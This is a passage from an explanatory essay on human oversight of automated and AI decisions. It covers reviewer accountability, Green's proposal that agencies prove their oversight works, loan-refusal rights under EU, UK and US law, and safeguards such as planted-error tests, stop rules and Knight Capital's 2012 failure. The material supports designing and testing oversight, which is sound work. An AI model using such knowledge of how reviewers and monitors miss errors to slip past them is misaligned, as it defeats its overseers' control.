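He also thinks the policies do harm. If a legislature believes officials will catch mistakes, it may allow an agency to use a system that would otherwise be unacceptable. The official then takes the blame for errors that the vendor and the agency's leaders were better placed to prevent. In this way, the law helps create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

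In a 2016 Wisconsin case, Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had considered a commercial risk score whose method the company kept secret. The state's supreme court allowed such scores, provided that they did not determine the sentence and that judges received written warnings about their limits. The court accepted the score partly because the judge still had discretion. It did not require evidence that the warnings would help judges use the scores better.

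### Making agencies prove that oversight works

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify in writing why one is appropriate for the decision, which it may not be if the decision depends heavily on individual judgment. The agency would also have to provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It could go ahead only if the public and its representatives reviewed the case and approved.

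Suppose a benefits agency tests its officers on 1,000 old claims for which it knows the right answers. The system gets 50 wrong. Working at their normal speed, the officers correct 15 of those errors but also change 25 correct results to wrong ones, which leaves 60 errors. Every law described above might accept these officers if they were trained and had the authority to override the system. Under Green's proposal, the agency would have to improve the arrangement or give it up.

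The written justification could also stop systems with flaws that human reviewers couldn't fix. The Australian department behind Robodebt would have had to defend income averaging in public before raising any debts, and outside lawyers could have pointed out that it didn't fit the legislation. But the process depends on who approves the system. Dutch legislators supported harsh rules on childcare benefits for years, and a parliament that wants to save money may approve a bad system.

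Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price reply differently in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), pointing out that people in such systems do more than correct errors. They may also be there to justify a decision, treat someone with dignity, take responsibility or slow the process down. An officer who catches few mistakes could still do one of these jobs well. The paper argues that lawmakers should state which role they intend and give the person what it requires. This complements Green's proposal more than it refutes it, because an agency could also test whether claimants understand the reasons they receive or feel heard, though it would be harder to agree on a pass mark.

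Another objection is that Green's test could protect bad human decisions. Few agencies have had to prove that their officials decide well without a computer. Flint's residents were worse off after the city stopped using its tool for finding defective pipes. Applying a demanding test only to new systems would favour whatever an agency does today. A fair test would compare officials alone, the system alone and the two together on the same cases, and count any improvement on current practice in the system's favour.

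Proof also costs money and goes out of date. A test of officers in March may be a poor guide to their performance in November, after a system update and a rise in their workload. A full public review would be excessive for a council that wants software to sort complaints about potholes, but it makes more sense for decisions such as removing a child from a family.

Existing law contains parts of Green's proposal. The AI Act will require public bodies, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights and describe their human oversight before they start using it. The American memorandum requires testing before use. Neither yet requires testing the overseers along with the software, under the conditions in which they will work.

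### One refused loan under each set of rules

A woman applies online for a car loan. The lender's system rejects her application within seconds because her credit file contains an unpaid debt that belongs to someone with the same name. She has a letter from the creditor confirming the mistake.

In the EU she can also use the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. Under it, a borrower can ask for human intervention whenever automated processing played a part in assessing whether they could repay. She can get an explanation, give her view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the refusal. Unlike under Article 22, she doesn't have to show that the decision was solely automated.

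| Rules | Who must look at her refusal? | When? | With what power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone at the lender, or at the credit agency if the lender drew strongly on its score | After she asks, normally within a month | To change the refusal or the score |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Someone at the lender | After she asks | To review the assessment and the refusal |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Nobody in particular, but trained staff must oversee the system | While the system is in use | To disregard, override or reverse its output |
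| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Someone at the lender | After she asks | To change the refusal |
| US, private lender | Nobody at the lender | No review required | None |
| US, federal agency using high-impact AI | An official, where appropriate | After she asks for a review or appeals | To change the refusal, under the agency's rules |
| California's rules, from 1 January 2027 | Probably nobody, because of the exemptions for financial data | No review required if an exemption applies | None if an exemption applies |

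None of these rules requires anyone to read her letter before the refusal takes effect. The European and British rules give her a review if she asks for one, and a competent reviewer with the letter should be able to correct the mistake quickly. The AI Act will add a duty to choose and train competent overseers, but one who watches for unusual patterns across thousands of applications may never see hers.

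If she applied to a private US lender, federal law entitles her to a notice, normally within 30 days of a completed application, that gives the main reasons for the refusal or explains how to get them. She can then dispute the debt with the credit bureau, which usually has 30 days to investigate. If the bureau removes the debt, she can apply again, and the same system may approve the loan without anyone at the lender having read her letter.

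## What organisations can do to keep decisions open to people

A lender doesn't need to wait for a law to have somebody read the borrower's letter before refusing her loan. Most of the safeguards it needs are ordinary management tools, such as lists, staffing limits, tests and drills. But they cost money, and any of them can become paperwork that changes nothing.

### A register of delegated decisions

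A deployer first has to know which decisions it has handed over. It can keep a register with an entry for every decision that a system makes or proposes. At the invented home insurer, one entry might state that the claims system settles or refuses claims below £1,000 by itself, and that the head of claims is accountable for the results. The entry would also name the people who can stop the system, and explain how the insurer would decide claims without it and how a customer can get a person to review a decision.

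The register is most useful when something changes. If the head of claims must sign the amended entry before anyone can raise a limit or accept a vendor's new default, a team leader who wants to raise a limit from £1,000 to £5,000 has to ask first.

The register should include simple rules as well as AI, since Robodebt's averaging was plain arithmetic. It should also cover more than purchased software. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, a manager at a national ministry reports that 94% of its staff use generative AI daily while the ministry is still writing its policies.

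If the insurer's register has 40 entries and each takes two hours a quarter to check, the checks take 320 hours a year, or about a fifth of one employee's time. The register fails if people stop updating it, or if the named person has no power over the system. A head of claims who can't change the staffing, the limits or the vendor's settings is still a moral crumple zone despite their seniority, because they would be blamed for failures they couldn't prevent.

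Responsibility can also get lost between teams. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes a global bank whose fraud-detection model worked well. But its alerts sometimes went to the wrong team or stayed unresolved because no group was clearly responsible for the next step. The bank mapped the process and reassigned responsibility at each decision point. The paper reports fewer delays afterwards but gives no figures.

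### Enough time, and no penalty for overriding

The head of claims can reverse the earlier review-time calculation to find out how many cases her team can properly check. If a proper check takes 14 minutes, a handler can do 30 in a seven-hour day, and ten handlers can do 300. She sets the daily cap at 300. If 600 proposals arrive in a day, the system holds back 300 until the insurer hires more handlers, accepts a delay or openly decides to automate some of the cases.

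With a cap, the insurer must either pay more wages or take longer over claims, and delay harms a customer with a burst pipe. The insurer could reduce that harm by capping only refusals and making small payments without review, since it would bear the loss from a mistaken payment itself. A cap fails if a manager with a backlog decides that five minutes per review is now enough. To resist that, the head of claims needs evidence of what handlers miss when they have less time.

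Handlers must also be free to use the time. Their appraisals shouldn't count overrides against them, and an override should take no more effort than an approval. If rejecting a proposal requires a report and accepting it takes one click, handlers have an incentive to accept. The insurer could ask for a one-sentence reason in both cases, which would slow everyone down slightly. It shouldn't reward overrides either, because handlers would start rejecting sound proposals.

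Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should review it. A handler whose bonus depends on closing claims quickly is therefore a poor choice of reviewer. Reviewers also need to see what happens to their corrections. Faas and colleagues concluded from their study of university tutors that better software can't make up for a missing link between overseers' corrections and the system's behaviour.

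### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Airports routinely test baggage screeners with software that adds images of guns, knives or bombs to the X-rays of about 1% to 4% of passengers' bags and records whether the screeners notice them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the output of AI agents in the same way.

Suppose the insurer is considering a new claims system that proposes decisions for handlers to approve. During a trial, the insurer mixes 200 wrong proposals into the handlers' normal work, using invented customers so that no real customer loses a payment. The handlers catch 60, a detection rate of 30%. With a sample of this size, the true rate is probably between 24% and 37%.

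The number of mistakes that reach customers depends on this rate:

wrong decisions that take effect = system's errors × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose also that the system gets 40 of every 1,000 claims wrong, while handlers working without it get 20 wrong. Managers had assumed that handlers would catch 90% of the system's errors.

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Handlers without the system | 20 |
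| System, if handlers caught 90% of its errors | 4 |
| System, with handlers catching 30% | 28 |
| System with no review | 40 |

At the measured rate, the insurer should not introduce the system, because customers would get 40% more wrong decisions than now. The managers' assumption supported introducing it, because it implied that the system would remove four-fifths of today's mistakes. Handlers would have to catch half of the system's errors to match their own record, and even 37% falls well short. The insurer could give handlers more time and repeat the test, or wait for a version that makes fewer than about 29 errors per 1,000 claims.

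Breaking down the audit results by type of error can help too. Perhaps handlers caught 50 of the 100 planted errors that were wrong dates, but only 10 of the 100 that were misread documents. A simple program can check dates, so handlers could spend their time on the documents. A full audit would also count the correct proposals that handlers wrongly change, which this calculation leaves out. Green's proposal would require public agencies to produce this kind of evidence before using an algorithm.

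The override rate can't replace a test with planted errors. If a system gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong and reviewers override exactly those 20, no wrong decisions remain. If it gets 100 wrong and reviewers override 10 of those and 10 correct results, 100 wrong decisions remain. The override rate is 2% in both cases. A falling rate may mean that the system has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking. If they still catch planted errors as often as before, the system has probably improved.

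The best evidence that planted errors measure how well people catch real ones comes from airport security. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. How well screeners spotted these images predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint.

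Buser and colleagues also worked out how many planted images each screener needed to see. About 100 gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, which takes about 170 images by the formula they tested. The insurer's 200 errors are enough to judge the arrangement, but divided among ten handlers they come to only 20 each, which is far too few to justify disciplining anyone.

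A believable wrong claim is probably harder to invent than a picture of a gun in a bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, found visible flaws even in the airport images. The flaws appeared in one image in six but had little effect on detection. Handlers who know about the test may be more careful than usual, or learn to recognise the fakes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people are judged by it. The insurer's test would take about 47 hours of handlers' time, plus the work of writing 200 plausible mistakes.

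### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A reviewer who notices that something is wrong also has to be able to stop it. In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because nobody stopped a faulty trading program quickly enough. The program was ordinary software, not AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened, as part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

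Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the program's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signalled to this function when an order was complete, and had not retested the function afterwards.

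On 1 August new orders triggered the old function, which kept buying and selling because its check for when to stop no longer worked. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw huge holdings build up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and breaching the limit did not block further orders.

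Knight had no procedure for halting the program, and its technical staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too.

Somebody at Knight could presumably have disconnected the program within minutes. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, Knight's staff had causal power but poor epistemic access, and they had no rule requiring them to stop the program first and investigate later. The SEC thought a written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the episode.

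Knight also paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), which was small compared with the trading loss it bore itself. So even a firm that pays for its own mistakes can neglect cheap precautions against them, and an insurer whose customers bear the consequences of many of its mistakes has less reason to take such precautions.

### Stopping a system and working without it

A useful stop rule authorises a particular person to halt the system when a specified sign appears, without asking permission. For example, the handler on duty might have to halt the claims system if refusals double within an hour, and a different person would decide when to restart it. Where software acts faster than people can, as at Knight, the stop has to be automatic.

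False alarms are the main drawback. If the insurer receives 600 claims over a seven-hour day, an hour-long stop delays about 86 of them. The rule stops working the first time a manager reprimands someone for a false alarm, because the next handler will wait until she is certain.

People will also hesitate to stop a system if they have no other way to do the work. The insurer could test whether they do by holding a drill once a quarter, switching the system off for a day. Its ten remaining handlers could decide 200 claims from scratch, and contractors could decide the other 400 for £25 each. Four drills would cost £40,000 a year, while the system saves the insurer £700,000 a year. The first drill would probably reveal that the old software licence had expired. If a full day is too disruptive, the insurer can start with the claims from one region.

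Drills can do damage too. In October 2011 Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery drill. One of its trading desks went on using the data when the market opened on Monday, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether it could prevent mistaken orders more generally. Planted errors carry the same risk, so an insurer must remove them before they lead to real payments or refusals.

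### How US banks challenge their models

Banks have used statistical models to make decisions for decades, and their regulators expect someone other than a model's developer to question it. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the current US guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), in April to replace guidance from 2011. The revised guidance recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it changed. It also describes an inventory of models, much like the register, and testing before and after a model goes into use.

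Lanzolla and colleagues describe how one lender tested a new model before using it. The risk team ran 100 existing client files through the model, and the managers who knew the clients compared the results with their own judgment. Where the model's result differed from a manager's judgment, the developers investigated whether the model had picked up a real pattern or a quirk of the data. The lender approved the model only once it understood the differences. The test takes experienced staff away from their clients, and it works only while the lender still has people who can judge a file without the model.

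The guidance has large gaps. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It excludes generative AI, AI agents and software that only follows fixed rules. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* reports that the agencies planned to ask for information about generative AI and agents.

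The guidance also defines model risk by its financial consequences. A lending model could be profitable and pass every test while refusing an applicant whose credit file contains somebody else's debt. The agencies cite their supervisory experience and industry feedback as evidence that effective challenge works. This is some evidence, but much weaker than a comparison of similar banks with and without effective challenge.

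### Personal responsibility in British finance

Britain focuses more on individuals. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, introduced about a decade ago, requires financial firms to assign responsibilities to named senior managers. Regulators must approve most of these managers in advance, and firms certify that certain other staff are fit for their jobs.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators that run the regime, applies the regime to AI without new rules. In October 2026 it published examples of good and bad practice, which National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) summarises. Senior managers should take reasonable steps to understand the AI risks in their areas, and human oversight should not be a box-ticking exercise. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees a model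 day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using it.

The FCA found that some firms had introduced AI before deciding how to govern it. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise them or challenge a decision. Their sector has unusually strict rules on personal responsibility, so naming senior managers as responsible evidently did not ensure that anyone prepared for AI, though it may have made such failures rarer.

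There is little other evidence about the regime's effect. The FCA (2026) reports that it decided 99.7% of applications for senior roles within the three-month deadline, but that only measures how quickly it processes applications. The *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the other regulator, notes that respondents wanted a simpler regime "without undermining its benefits". This suggests that the industry sees some value in the regime, though firms' opinions can't show whether it prevents harm.

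The government and the regulators are loosening the regime to cut costs. Changes announced in April 2026 reduce the number of certified roles by around 15%. Further proposals, open for consultation until 22 January 2027, would end certification. Some firms would also only have to notify regulators when they appoint people to certain posts, such as head of internal audit. According to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026), the regulators accept that a lighter burden may increase risk, and plan to introduce any new rules in the second half of 2027. Senior managers would still be accountable for their areas.

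### Remedies that still need testing

Mitchell and colleagues list many other ways to help people oversee AI agents. They test none of these in the paper, but research from other settings is relevant to several.

Reviewers could record their own decision before they see the system's, which should prevent anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that making people think before they accept an AI's advice can reduce overreliance. They add that users may dislike systems that do this. At the insurer, deciding first would also use up much of the time the system saves, so it makes most sense for large or disputed claims.

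Employers could also enforce breaks or rotate people between tasks. The screeners whom Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position about every 20 minutes, but the study didn't test whether that helped. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* includes an experiment on breaks during an hour of screening and a four-month field study of how long screeners work at a stretch. Searching X-ray images differs from following an agent's plan, so employers shouldn't simply copy the airports' timetable.

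Regular practice without AI is meant to preserve the skills that reviewers and fallback teams need. The colonoscopy studies give some reason to try it, but neither tested whether scheduled practice prevents a decline. The insurer could have each handler decide claims without AI for half a day every month. Handlers would still be doing useful work, only more slowly, so the insurer would lose little output. The practice is likely to fail because managers cancel it in busy months.

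One of the new proposals is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, since a person who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. This sounds plausible, but a reviewer who knows about the measure can request documents without reading them.

Planted errors currently have the strongest support of these remedies, and an employer can use them to test the others. The insurer could give half of its handlers breaks and see whether those handlers catch more planted errors than the rest.

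### Contracts, auditors and public figures

A deployer has the most influence over its vendor before signing the contract. The insurer could insist on a right to run its own tests, notice before any default changes, an off switch, and copies of its decision records in a format that other software can read. The vendor may charge more for these terms, or refuse them to a small customer. The Federal Reserve notes that banks might not receive a vendor's code or data, but still expects them to check that the product works. The rights to run tests and receive records are useful only if someone at the insurer uses them.

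Managers may struggle to see gaps in arrangements they designed. When a new SEC rule required Knight to review its controls in 2011, its staff mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. Their written description also left out a major trading desk until July 2012. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, although the rule required him to certify that its controls complied.

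An outside auditor might ask what is missing, but has a reason to please the client who pays. The SEC's settlement with Knight reduced that problem. Knight had to hire and pay an independent consultant, but the SEC could object to its choice, and Knight had to give the consultant access to its files and staff. The consultant had to send the report to Knight and the SEC at the same time, so Knight could not soften it first. An audit of an AI system could use the same arrangement. The auditor would learn more by planting errors and watching a shutdown drill as well as reading the policies.

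Public reporting would let customers and researchers compare deployers. An insurer could publish how many cases each reviewer decides in a day, what share of planted errors they catch, and how often appeals succeed. But an insurer that reports a detection rate of 30% may look worse than a rival that reports nothing, which helps explain the MIT FutureTech study's finding that companies disclose little about AI risks. Requiring every insurer to report would remove that disadvantage. In British finance, the FCA has said that firms' incident reports must cover significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). These reports help the regulator spot patterns, but customers may not see them.

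On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

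A company that misses these deadlines breaks no law, although it may find it awkward to break a public promise to the president. The December agreement also covers only these six companies, not the many organisations that use their products. Even if an auditor approves the model behind the insurer's claims system, the insurer still has to check for itself whether its handlers notice when the system is wrong.
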